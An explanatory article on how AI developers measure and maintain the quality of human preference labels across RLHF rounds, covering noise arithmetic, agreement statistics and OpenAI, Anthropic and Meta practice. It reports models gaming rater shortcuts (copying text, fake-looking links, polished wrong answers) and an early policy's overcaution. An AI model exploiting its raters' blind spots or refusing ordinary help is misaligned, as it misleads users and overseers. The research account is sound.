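# Quality Control of Human Raters Across Repeated Rounds of Preference-Data Collection

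## How preference labels train a model, and how their quality is measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. A rater reads a prompt and two answers to it, then records which answer is better. This record is called a preference label. Companies also call raters annotators, labellers, crowdworkers or contractors. Developers train a second model on many thousands of labels to score answers, use the scores to adjust the language model, and then collect new labels on the adjusted model's answers. Quality control of raters means measuring how reliable the labels are and keeping them reliable from round to round, while the answers, the instructions and often the raters change.

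Preference labels are used because ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, and nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the alternative to two groups who independently proposed in 2011 to infer the objective from comparisons. People can also often recognise a good answer that they could not have written, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives as a core reason why such data work so well. However, the raters' mistakes enter the objective too, and Kaufmann and colleagues mention the worry that a model may learn to exploit errors in human judgement.

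### One round of training

A round begins with a language model that can already follow instructions. In reinforcement learning, this model is called the policy, the term for whatever produces the behaviour being trained. The developer gives it a prompt and draws two answers, which differ because the model picks its words partly at random. A rater reads both and chooses the better one. In some interfaces, the rater also scores how much better it is on a scale of five or eight points, though developers often reduce this score to a plain choice before training. As Lambert points out, both answers may be wrong, in which case the "chosen" label marks the less bad one.

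Next the developer fits the reward model, a network that reads a prompt with one answer and outputs a single number, the answer's score. It is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that produces the number. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects scores to labels:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every answer would change nothing and a score has no meaning by itself. To fit the model, the developer computes a loss for each label and adjusts the network until the average loss is as low as it will go:

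loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected)

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes training on preference labels as logistic regression on the difference between two answers' scores. Each label shifts that difference toward the chosen answer, in proportion to one minus the probability the model gave that answer. If the model gives A a 90% chance, a label for B therefore has nine times the effect of a label for A, and the difference settles at that level when labels for A outnumber labels for B by nine to one.

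In the last step the raters drop out. The policy writes answers to a large stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Here lies much of the point of having a separate reward model: a limited number of labels can steer training on any number of answers that no rater ever sees. It is also how a fault in the labels spreads. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) gives the usual objective, which in plain notation is:

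maximise: average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how differently two models spread probability over possible answers, and β sets how strongly the model is penalised for moving away from its starting point. The penalty is used because the reward model's scores are reliable only for answers similar to those that raters compared. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) says the penalty is meant to prevent overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls.

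The same limit explains why developers repeat the process. After training, the policy writes answers unlike the ones that raters saw, so the reward model's scores for them are extrapolations. The developer therefore draws new pairs from the new policy, collects labels on them, refits the reward model and trains the policy again. Each cycle is a round, and the labels collected in one period are a batch. Lambert considers labels on the current family of models particularly important for effective training, though he says the need for them is not well documented. Vendors also deliver labels in instalments. In Lambert's example of a smaller contract, worth about $500,000, the vendor delivers a batch each week for six weeks. The first weeks are for calibration, and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches. The team hopes to see the model improve by week four or five.

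Each round gives raters pairs that no earlier round contained, so passing a quality check in one round is weak evidence of quality in the next.

### What random mistakes do to the scores

Random errors, such as a slip of the hand or a click without reading, are unrelated to what the answers contain. Systematic errors favour some feature of an answer, such as length, and are more dangerous because training can amplify that feature. This section covers random errors first because their effect can be calculated from the Bradley-Terry formula with simple arithmetic.

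Take a pair on which 90% of careful judgments would favour answer A. The correct score gap is ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20. Now let raters flip 20% of their labels at random. A wins a label when a rater favours A and does not flip, or favours B and does:

0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.74

The reward model fits the observed 74%, so the reward gap falls to ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05. A still scores higher, but by less than half the correct margin. A rater who clicks at random on 40% of pairs and labels the rest carefully will produce a 20% flip rate, because half of the random clicks will be wrong.

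The flips shrink large gaps more than small ones. If 99% of raters would truly choose A, the gap should be 4.60, but under the same flips it is 1.35, because no answer's recorded share can now exceed 80%. Two pairs whose gaps should differ by 2.4 points differ by only 0.3. The reward model still scores the better answer higher, but it can hardly separate a clear win from an overwhelming one. Smaller rewards also make the policy move less in training, because halving every reward has the same effect as doubling β, the weight on the penalty term.

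Mistakes may also cluster on close calls. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates a noisier judge by dividing every gap by a number called the temperature. At a temperature of 2, a pair that was labelled correctly 90% of the time drops to 75%, almost the same as under the 20% flips. But a 99% pair drops only to 91%, compared with 79% under the flips. Blind clicking probably produces errors like the flips, while honest difficulty in seeing a difference produces errors like those at a higher temperature. This suggests checking for carelessness on easy pairs, because a rater who finds the work hard still gets most of them right.

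As long as raters flip fewer than half of their labels, the right answer still has a majority, and collecting more labels can reveal it. When 20% of labels are flipped, detecting the same preference between two closely matched responses takes about 2.8 times as many labels (1/0.6²). *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves a robustness guarantee at any flip rate below one half, but for a family of loss functions that excludes the Bradley-Terry loss.

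Experiments show that reward models tolerate label noise up to a point. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports on reward models built from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, and trained on HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset, with growing shares of random labels. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, accuracy was 80.4% with a quarter of the labels random, 75.7% with half and 72.2% with three quarters. With all labels random, it was 53.2%, close to chance. Accuracy fell more on the hard chat questions than on average, from 67.8% to 54.8% as the random share rose from a quarter to three quarters. In the simulations of *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from their noiseless versions, and the results still followed the predicted trend, though slightly less closely. The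 paper's tentative explanation is that more labels are needed for the noise to average out.

### Measuring agreement

A developer who knew the flip rate could correct for it, but it is usually unknown because there is no answer key for which response is better. Developers can observe whether raters agree with one another, and inter-annotator agreement has become the standard measure of label quality.

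Raw agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It flatters them, since two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, from 1960, takes chance out:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two raters agree on 63% of pairs, a figure Anthropic reported for its preference data in 2022, and each picks the first answer about as often as the second. Chance agreement is then 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, the fair-coin case in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers. Kappa is (0.63 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.26, about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

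Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one label dominates. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when a model should use what it remembers about a user, one checker approved all 200 test pairs and another approved 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but their kappa was 0, because chance alone would produce that much agreement given how often each said yes. Preference labels mostly avoid this problem because a developer can keep the two labels nearly balanced by shuffling which answer comes first. The problem remains in screening tasks, where nearly every item passes.

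Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. In the example above, it is 1 − 0.37/0.50, again 0.26. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a review of agreement measures in language research, notes that alpha accepts any number of raters, tolerates missing labels and can count a near miss as less serious than a reversal. Labelling campaigns need all three properties when each rater sees a different part of the data.

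When raters give scores, say from 1 to 100, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the total variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers rather than from differences between raters and leftover noise. One version of the ICC applies to a single rater's scores and another to the average of several raters' scores.

### From agreement to error, and where the inference fails

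If every pair has a right answer, agreement carries information about accuracy. Let two raters each err with probability e, independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

Agreement of 63% implies an error rate e of about 24.5%. At 72.6%, the agreement OpenAI reported for its raters in 2022, e is about 16%, or a third lower. A majority vote also reduces errors of this sort. If each rater is wrong 24.5% of the time, the majority would be wrong on about 15% of pairs with three raters and about 10% with five.

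These figures are optimistic because they assume that every pair is equally hard. If instead 26% of pairs are obvious and raters guess at random between the two responses on the other 74%, they will still agree 63% of the time, but the error rate will be 37%, and collecting more votes won't make the labels on the hard pairs more accurate. For raters who err equally often and independently, uneven difficulty can only raise the average error rate for a given level of agreement, so 24.5% is the lowest error rate consistent with 63% agreement.

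When raters share a mistake, their agreement no longer indicates that their labels are correct. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes a labeller who rewards confidence even when the answer is wrong. If every rater on a project does that, they will agree closely on false labels. In James's terms, taken from measurement theory, agreement shows reliability, meaning that people apply a scheme consistently, but it does not establish validity, meaning that the scheme captures what it should. Oversimplified instructions can raise agreement, and so can tight deadlines, because hurried people fall back on the same shortcuts. A manager who pays or dismisses raters by how well they match the others may therefore be encouraging uniformity rather than accuracy. Catching a shared mistake requires evidence from outside the group, such as an expert's label or a checkable fact.

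### Disagreement that is not error

The calculation also assumed that every pair has a right answer, but many don't. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets that keep each rater's label: MultiPref, with about 10,000 pairs and four raters per pair, and HelpSteer2, with about 12,000 pairs and three to five raters per pair. It counted a pair as diverging when raters disagreed about which answer was better, leaving out pairs where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. In MultiPref 39% of pairs diverged, and in HelpSteer2 24% did. A version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

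The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories, allowing several causes for one pair. Length was the most common cause, present in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. For example, two answers to a prompt asking whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift were 356 and 53 words long. Formatting was a cause in 20% and 32% of the two samples, respectively, and prompts with two reasonable readings in 20% and 22%. Factual errors and broken output, which one rater might have missed, appeared in 14% and 24%. The researchers conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste and should not be treated as noise.

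That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the method allows. The categories describe how the two answers differ, and the researchers assigned them by reading the pairs afterwards, without asking the raters. If a rater clicked carelessly on a pair of unequal length, the result would be counted as a disagreement about length. Assigning the categories also took judgment, and three of the researchers agreed with a kappa of just under 0.6. Still, it is hard to argue that either group of raters was wrong about the necklace question.

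Standard reward models produced score gaps about as large on contested pairs as on pairs where raters agreed. In principle, a Bradley-Terry model trained on every individual label should give the two responses in an evenly split pair equal scores. Zhang and colleagues tested whether small gaps identified the contested pairs, using a measure on which 0.5 is chance. Their Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, and training on all the labels instead of the majority vote did not help. Models that predicted the spread of opinion as well as the average reached 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2, which shows that the labels contained information about disagreement that the usual training did not capture.

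Labels can also differ for reasons other than error and taste. Drawing on sixty years of survey research, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some labels record no preference at all. People with no view on a question will answer anyway, and may answer differently next time. Others form a view on the spot from whatever they happen to notice. Still others have firm views but interpret the question differently, so that "helpful" means informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. The researchers accept that labels are probably sound when one answer is clearly better, but are concerned about value-laden questions such as what counts as harmful. A careless rater needs replacing and an ambiguous instruction needs rewriting, while a real difference of taste should be kept. An agreement figure does not distinguish between these cases. Showing raters the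 same item twice separates some of the cases, since a rater with a settled minority taste will repeat the choice and a rater without one may not.

### How many raters a reliable label needs

Until recently, published work on preference data mostly reported agreement between single raters, without measuring how reliability grows as a developer adds more raters. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) measured this growth in *Same Words, Different Judgments*. They took 100 conversations from PRISM, a public collection of people's chats with language models, each with two candidate replies, and recruited crowdworkers in the United States at $12 an hour. Half read the replies and half heard a synthetic voice speak them. Each worker scored the replies to 20 prompts on a slider from 1 to 100. After attention checks, 94 people remained, which gave roughly nine scores per reply in each format.

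The ICC for a single rater was 0.24 in text and 0.31 in audio. The researchers used a guideline from medical research that grades reliability below 0.5 as poor, 0.5 to 0.75 as moderate and 0.75 to 0.9 as good. By this guideline, a single rater's reliability is poor, while averaging three or four raters makes it moderate. Averaging about nine raters gives 0.81 in audio, which is good, and 0.74 in text, which is just below the threshold for good.

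The growth follows a simple rule. Averaging k raters divides the part of the variation that comes from raters and noise by k and leaves the part that comes from the answers alone:

ICC of k raters = k × ICC₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC₁)

With the text value of 0.241 for ICC₁, this gives a reliability of 0.49 for three raters and 0.56 for four. Reaching 0.75 would take ten raters, and reaching 0.9 would take 29. Across the study's 95% interval for a single text rater, the number needed for a good label ranges from eight to fifteen.

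The researchers also computed Krippendorff's alpha on the workers' final choices in the same data, coding each choice as first reply, tie or second reply. Alpha was near zero (0.03 for text and 0.01 for audio), but it is a misleading measure of label quality here. The workers had seen the replies in opposite orders, so two people who preferred the same reply would often have recorded opposite codes.

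It is uncertain how far these numbers apply to commercial labelling, because they come from untrained workers scoring innocuous replies one at a time. A trained rater choosing between two answers side by side may well be more consistent. The need for extra raters also varied a great deal from pair to pair. A single person picked the same winner as the full panel on 76 to 78% of prompts when an AI model's scores for the two replies were far apart, but on 49 to 52%, no better than chance, when the scores were close.

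A developer with a budget for nine labels can collect all nine on one pair of responses or one on each of nine pairs. There is good reason to spread them out when training the reward model, because the fit averages random errors over many similar pairs and the model learns more from nine prompts than from one. Spreading them out is a poor way to judge raters, though, because when two responses are close in quality, comparing one person's label with one other person's reveals almost nothing about either rater.

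## OpenAI and Anthropic, 2019 to 2022: close supervision and light vetting

The first teams to train language models on preference labels differed in how closely they supervised their raters. OpenAI's researchers first left quality control to a labelling company, were unhappy with the result, and supervised their raters closely from then on. Anthropic's researchers picked people who wrote well and mostly left the judging to them. Both teams published enough about their methods for us to compare them, although they gave their raters quite different tasks.

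### Labels collected while the model trained

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tuned a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on four tasks. Two were to continue a book passage in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style, and two were to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Raters hired through the labelling company Scale AI picked the best of four outputs at a time. About 5,000 labels were enough for the style tasks, and the researchers could collect them all before training began. For the summaries, they used up to 60,000 labels and collected them during training.

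The researchers fitted the reward model once before training the policy and retrained it 19 times during training, each time from scratch on all the labels so far. For new labels, raters always judged the current policy's summaries. Training paused whenever labels fell behind schedule, and the schedule required three quarters of the labels due during training to arrive by the halfway point. Raters preferred the resulting summaries to those of a policy trained on the same number of labels for the original model's summaries, by 64% to 36% on Reddit posts and by a similar margin on news. These comparisons were noisy, however. On Reddit posts, raters also preferred a policy trained on 30,000 labels to the one trained on 60,000.

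The pace made quality control difficult. Scale tested raters by mixing in items on which several trusted raters had agreed, and removed people who did badly. But by the time a rater had failed enough of these items to be removed, some of their labels had already been used to train the reward model. The researchers often didn't discover a drop in quality until a training run had ended. The test items also came from the original model, so they looked less like the real work as the policy changed.

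An earlier version of the task used scores from 1 to 10, which drifted during training as raters adjusted to the policy's changing output. A rater who gave mostly sevens and eights could also pass the filter. Choosing the best of four partly avoids the drift, because a rater who becomes stricter with everything will still pick the same winner.

One night a programming error reversed the sign of the reward. Raters had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the policy quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text. The researchers were asleep and found out when training had finished. They later suggested that any rater should be able to halt a run, as workers on a Toyota assembly line can halt production.

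To measure label quality, two of the researchers labelled each of 100 items that five raters had answered. On Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with each other 61% of the time, the raters agreed with one another 46% of the time, and a rater agreed with a researcher 38% of the time. Guessing would give 25%. The paper's main text pairs these figures slightly differently from its appendix, which has the full table. Raters who agree more with one another than with the researchers may be following a standard of their own. The eight-point gap is about one and a half times its standard error, so it would be weak evidence by itself, but the summaries supported the same conclusion.

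### Summarisers that copied

The policies trained on 60,000 labels learned to copy. They took 71% of their sentences whole from the source on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. They copied selectively, skipping greetings and other preamble. Raters preferred these summaries to the human-written reference summaries 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% on news. But raters preferred the first three sentences of the source to the policies' summaries, by 55% to 45% on Reddit and 60% to 40% on news.

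Ziegler and colleagues gave two explanations. The first is that raters were following the instructions, which told them to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and copying is the easiest way to be accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, they found 26 of the copying policy's Reddit summaries accurate, compared with 8 from a model trained on the reference summaries. The second explanation is that raters who looked mainly for copying could work fast, because it is quick to check whether a sentence appears in the source, and the researchers failed to notice and penalise this.

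The researchers could not have noticed this from the headline results, because the raters who judged the finished policies came from the same pool as those whose labels had trained them. A shortcut that the raters shared would count as quality in both training and evaluation. The researchers called this kind of evaluation "perilous" and published samples so that readers could judge for themselves. They concluded that data quality had limited the experiments and that collecting labels continuously had made the quality worse. They planned to collect labels in batches instead, with the reward model frozen while the policy trained, which would leave time to check the labels before using them.

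### Batches, feedback and constant contact

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues carried out that plan on Reddit posts, with larger models and about 65,000 labels. The researchers first compared many summaries themselves, hired a few raters to do the same, and discussed the disagreements before writing instructions for a larger group. Kaufmann and colleagues describe this new process as an attempt to close the gap between what researchers wanted and what raters rewarded.

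New raters went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some pairs, they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Those who met minimum requirements for speed and agreement with the researchers stayed on. After training, raters first read each summary without the original post and wrote down what it seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that are hard to notice after reading the post. They then read the post and compared the summaries on a nine-point scale, from confidence that one was better to confidence that the other was.

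Most pairs went to only one rater, but 10 to 20% of each rater's work came from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare raters and show them where they disagreed. The researchers sometimes labelled pairs too. The team also ran a shared chat room, held office hours and occasional video calls, and dismissed the weakest performers.

Raters agreed with researchers on 77% of pairs, while researchers agreed with each other on 73%. The 77% figure is the one usually quoted, but it comes from favourable conditions, since it covers only pairs in which both summaries came from one early model and neither person was indifferent. For the whole training set, the researchers estimated their agreement with raters at 73%. The difference in the first comparison is within the margins of error, two and four points respectively, so it does not show that raters understood the task better than the researchers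 did. The comparison does suggest that raters had learned the researchers' standard about as well as the researchers shared it.

The new raters also seem to have judged copied text differently. In 2019, raters preferred the opening sentences of a Reddit post to the reference summary 97% of the time. In 2020, such extracts did poorly, and the larger of the two trained policies copied no more than the model it started from. Supervision is unlikely to be the whole reason, because the 2020 team also filtered the posts and reference summaries more strictly and started from a model already trained to write summaries, a step that had greatly reduced copying in the 2019 experiments too.

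On news articles, raters still preferred the first three sentences to the reference summaries, and this time Stiennon and colleagues investigated why. They read the raters' explanations for the 20 cases, out of 143, in which raters had favoured the opening sentences by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Thirteen of the reference summaries left out a key point of the article, and ten contained information that was not in it. The references were "highlights" from news sites, written for readers who had already seen the headline. The researchers concluded that the raters had been reasonable. Some of what looked like rater fault in 2019 may therefore have been due to poor reference summaries, at least for news.

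Even under closer supervision, raters tended to prefer longer summaries, so the trained policies wrote longer summaries than the references. After a correction for length, raters preferred the larger policy's summaries roughly 65% of the time, about five points less than before. The reward model gave length more weight than raters did. When people edited a summary to improve it and also made it shorter, other raters preferred the edit 76% of the time, while the larger reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

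The researchers also worried about labeler drift, their term for a gradual change in the criteria raters apply as new people join and experienced ones settle into habits. To check for it, they had raters in most batches compare summaries from an early, fixed model with human-written references. The share of raters choosing the reference stayed roughly constant over time; a shift would probably have meant that their standard had changed. This control is sensible and takes little effort, but it can only detect changes that affect this kind of pair. Raters might judge early models' summaries consistently while changing how they judge the more polished ones that later policies write.

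Some evidence suggests that those later pairs were harder. When both summaries came from the same early model, raters agreed with one another 69 to 71% of the time, depending on the model's size. When both came from the larger trained policy, they agreed 60% of the time, with a standard error of six points. The researchers themselves agreed on only about 65% of the hardest pairs. Their agreement rose to about 95% on pairs they had discussed, though discussion may only have produced a shared opinion.

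OpenAI kept this approach for its next summarisation project. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) reports that a second rater often commented in detail on the first rater's work, and that the first rater could reply.

### Screening forty contractors

InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, had a broader task than summarizing Reddit posts: it had to answer whatever OpenAI's customers typed, including requests on sensitive subjects. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, therefore added a screening test before the training stage. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers by quality, and the researchers compared both sets of judgments with their own. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded out of seven, and said which topics and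 cultural groups they felt able to judge. The cutoffs were 75% agreement on both flagging and ranking and a grade of six for the replies, but they were soft, and the final choice was subjective. The researchers selected about 40 people, keeping the group small so that they could stay in close touch with it.

These raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The researchers also hired a second group from the same suppliers, without a screening test, to see whether people who had contributed no training labels would like the model too. That group agreed 77.3% of the time, a difference too large for sampling error to explain. The test selected people for sensitivity to harmful text and agreement with the researchers, which doesn't necessarily make them agree with one another, so the lower figure doesn't mean that screening made raters worse. The second group may also have had easier pairs,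 because it compared finished models, some of which differed greatly in quality. Still, the result shows that agreement among raters is a poor measure of whether a screening test has worked.

In a more useful test, the researchers divided the training raters into five groups, trained reward models on the labels of four groups, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of raters in the fifth group 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for raters whose labels they had trained on. So only about three points of accuracy depended on which raters were in the training set. The unscreened group also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training raters did.

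Raters ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, which saved time because they had to read the prompt only once. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, and the errors in those pairs are not independent. A rater who puts the best of nine answers last gets eight pairs wrong with one mistake. Ouyang and colleagues found that the reward model overfitted when they shuffled all the pairs as if they were separate observations, so they kept the pairs from each ranking together as a unit. To save money, they had most comparisons judged by only one rater each, and they acknowledged that this hid where raters would have disagreed.

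The instructions changed during the project. Most notably, raters were told to put helpfulness to the user first when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A rater who followed both sets of instructions perfectly might label the same pair in opposite ways, which would look like inconsistency or drift to someone who saw only the labels.

At least one instruction to raters probably caused a fault in the model. The researchers had asked raters to reward humility about what one can know, and the finished model hedged too much. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the outcome and listed the factors involved. The researchers suspected that raters had rewarded hedging and that the reward model had learned to do the same. If so, screening raters would not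 have prevented the fault, because they were following instructions.

### Anthropic: choosing raters by their writing

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations with the model would also be good judges of its answers. Writing is easier to assess by eye than preference labels, which a reviewer can check only by redoing the comparison. They gave raters little guidance on what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and hoped that a large and varied dataset would be worth about as much as a smaller, more thoroughly checked one.

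Most raters were US-based workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. A worker chatted with the model about anything that text could help with. At each turn the model gave two replies, and the worker picked the better one, which then became part of the conversation. Early on, roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data. Rather than assess everyone, the researchers read conversations by these 20, judged them on sophistication and variety, and made a list of workers to keep. They banned a few others for very poor work. Contractors from the freelancing site Upwork went through similarly light vetting. The selected workers could reach the researchers by email and in a chat channel, but this contact was mainly about pay and problems.

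The team filtered the labels in one way, by discarding comparisons where workers marked the strength of their preference at the weakest setting. The researchers did not remove any workers for disagreeing with them.

In a later check, researchers and workers agreed on only about 63% of pairs, which the researchers called poor compared with OpenAI's figures. The check covered about 320 pairs, so sampling error alone is around five points in either direction. The researchers also suspected that these pairs were unusually hard, because their reward model (which they call a preference model) was several points less accurate on them than on the full test set. The true figure may therefore be somewhat higher. The low agreement does not support the guess that good writers make good judges, but it does not refute it either, because the researchers did not compare these workers with workers who wrote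 badly.

### Five weeks of weekly updates

Anthropic's data came in three parts. For the first, workers talked to a model that had received no training on preference labels. For the second, the model usually wrote 16 replies and an early reward model picked the best to show the workers. For the third, workers talked to policies trained by reinforcement learning, which the researchers replaced roughly every week for about five weeks. These weekly rounds produced 22,000 comparisons, all on helpfulness.

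The researchers collected data in weekly rounds because the reward model was less accurate when both answers had high scores. Bai and colleagues attributed this to a combination of three effects: good answers are harder to tell apart, the training data contained few of them, and two answers above a high threshold tend to have similar scores. A better policy would write more high-scoring answers for workers to compare, giving the next reward model more to learn from. Because training tends to make a policy's answers more alike, the researchers kept several versions in use at once to preserve variety.

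Each week they trained new reward models on the old and new labels together, and then trained new policies. They called this online training, but it differs from what OpenAI had tried in 2019 and is close to the batch method that Ziegler and colleagues had recommended, with short batches.

The final reward model predicted workers' choices 74% of the time on the first part of the data, 70% on the second and 67% on the third. The researchers took the decline as a sign that better answers are harder to distinguish.

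Workers clearly preferred the policies from the weekly rounds to earlier ones, but those policies also had about 20% more data and better training settings. The researchers therefore ran a controlled experiment with two policies trained under identical settings. They trained one on about 44,000 comparisons from the first part of the data and the other on the same total, with about 15,000 from each of the three parts. Workers preferred the policy trained on the mixture, and the researchers concluded that online training works and that the gains did not come merely from more data or better settings.

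The experiment did not control for the raters. The researchers warned that the group of workers changed during the project and that the quality of their work probably improved. The first part of the data came from the beginning, before or during the vetting, and the third part came from the end. The mixture may have done better because it contained better answers, or because more careful people had labelled it. The researchers also mentioned a possible effect in the other direction. Because they discouraged repetition, workers who had done the task many times may have drifted into more esoteric conversations.

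Another difficulty is that current workers judged the two policies. If the group's taste had changed over the project, a policy trained partly on recent labels would suit them better even if the early labels had been just as careful. The researchers had some reason to suspect such a change, because workers saw smaller differences between the untrained models than in an earlier experiment. The researchers attributed this mainly to a change in how the models chose words, but thought that a different workforce, or higher expectations among people used to better models, might also have contributed.

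Either of two fairly cheap additions would have helped separate these explanations. Late workers could have relabelled a sample of early pairs, which would have shown directly whether the labels had changed. Or each week's work could have included a fixed kind of comparison, as OpenAI's batches did in 2020. Without either, the result supports weekly updating as a whole, including any changes in the workforce, but does not show how much of the benefit came from the fresher answers.

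### Errors that raters let through

Anthropic's researchers told workers that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward only answers that were both honest and helpful. But the researchers did not expect much fact-checking, and workers often preferred replies with broken web links, which they could have caught by clicking. This error is systematic because links make an answer look well researched, and a policy trained on these preferences can learn to supply them.

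Other errors would have taken effort to catch. The trained policy gave a fluent account of the origin of the word "gaol" but made small mistakes in the Old French and Latin forms that most readers would need a reference book to notice. Bai and colleagues concluded that once a model's errors become subtle enough, raters stop penalising them and training no longer discourages them.

The reward model had a related weakness. On a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, it chose correctly 86% of the time, but its three most confident mistakes all favoured a polished, misleading answer over an admission of ignorance. In the worst case, a question about how American presidential elections work, it strongly preferred an explanation that gave the wrong number of electors. The researchers had written this explanation by hand, whereas the answers that workers compared came from language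 models, so the workers' labels may not be the only cause of the mistake.

Some faults came from the task itself. To collect data on harmful behaviour, the researchers asked workers to provoke the model and choose the more harmful reply, which then continued the conversation. As a result, the data contained almost no examples of a good answer deep in a hostile conversation. Policies from an earlier stage of the project were overcautious and told users to seek therapy at the slightest sign of displeasure. Early on, the researchers had asked workers to provoke harm but choose the least harmful reply, which some workers found confusing and did incorrectly.

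### More labels or better ones

The published agreement figures measure different things, so they are not directly comparable, though they seem to favour OpenAI's method. The last column corrects for chance agreement, as kappa does, and assumes that raters choose each option equally often.

| Project | Who agreed with whom | Agreement | Chance | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit | raters with researchers | 38% | 25% | 0.17 |
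| Stiennon and colleagues, one early model | raters with researchers | 77% | 50% | 0.54 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, all training data | raters with researchers | 73% | 50% | 0.46 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, screened | raters with raters | 72.6% | 50% | 0.45 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, unscreened | raters with raters | 77.3% | 50% | 0.55 |
| Bai and colleagues | raters with researchers | 63% | 50% | 0.26 |

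The rise from 0.17 to about 0.5 between OpenAI's first two projects is the best evidence for close supervision, because both used summaries of Reddit posts. But the models and the form of the question changed along with the management of raters. Anthropic's workers judged open-ended conversations, where honest people may disagree more.

The effect of the noisier labels can be roughly calculated. If the researchers' choices are the target and all errors are random, the number of labels needed to detect a given preference is proportional to 1/(2a − 1)², where a is the rate of agreement with researchers. One OpenAI label at 77% agreement is then as informative as about 4.3 Anthropic labels at 63%, or about 2.3 if Anthropic's sample was unrepresentative and the true rate was 68%. Anthropic collected roughly 160,000 comparisons, about two and a half times as many as OpenAI's summarisation project.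 That extra volume was roughly enough to make up for the noisier labels if the rate was 68%, but not if it was the measured 63%.

OpenAI's own results partly support favoring volume. Stiennon and colleagues tried leaving out raters who agreed less with the researchers, and the reward model did not improve. Labels that raters had marked with low confidence were less useful than the others but still better to keep than to drop. Both results are what one would expect if the errors were random. But the worst performers had already gone, during training or by dismissal, so the results are weak evidence about an unscreened workforce.

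Anthropic had a similar result. Its largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, although the researchers had trained it to predict the workers' choices. The workers' individual mistakes may have partly cancelled out in training. An earlier stage of preference training, which didn't use the workers' labels, may also have helped.

The case for diversity is weaker than the case for volume. The researchers hoped to use the wisdom of a crowd, but if 20 people supplied 80% of the data, most of the judgments came from a group smaller than OpenAI's team of 40. The conversations may have been varied, but any habit those 20 people shared would run through most of the dataset.

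Both methods also fall short when raters share a habit. More labels would not have corrected the preference for dead links, because most of the additional workers would not have clicked either. Removing people who disagreed with the majority might have made matters worse by excluding the few who did click. Exposing such an error takes someone outside the group who checks particular answers, as OpenAI's researchers did with the 20 news summaries. That takes time from the people a company can least spare. Stiennon and colleagues needed thousands of hours from raters and a good deal of their own time, and cited the expense as the reason they could not collect enough human-written summaries for a fair comparison with ordinary supervised training.

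## Llama 2 and Llama 3: comparisons get harder as the model improves

Meta collected preference labels on a larger scale than OpenAI or Anthropic had reported. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes more than 1.4 million comparisons, about nine times Anthropic's total, used to train the chat version of a publicly downloadable language model. The labels arrived in 14 weekly batches, and raters reported increasingly often that they could hardly tell the two answers apart. The model's improvement is the more likely cause, though a manager who looked only at the figures might have thought the raters were getting worse.

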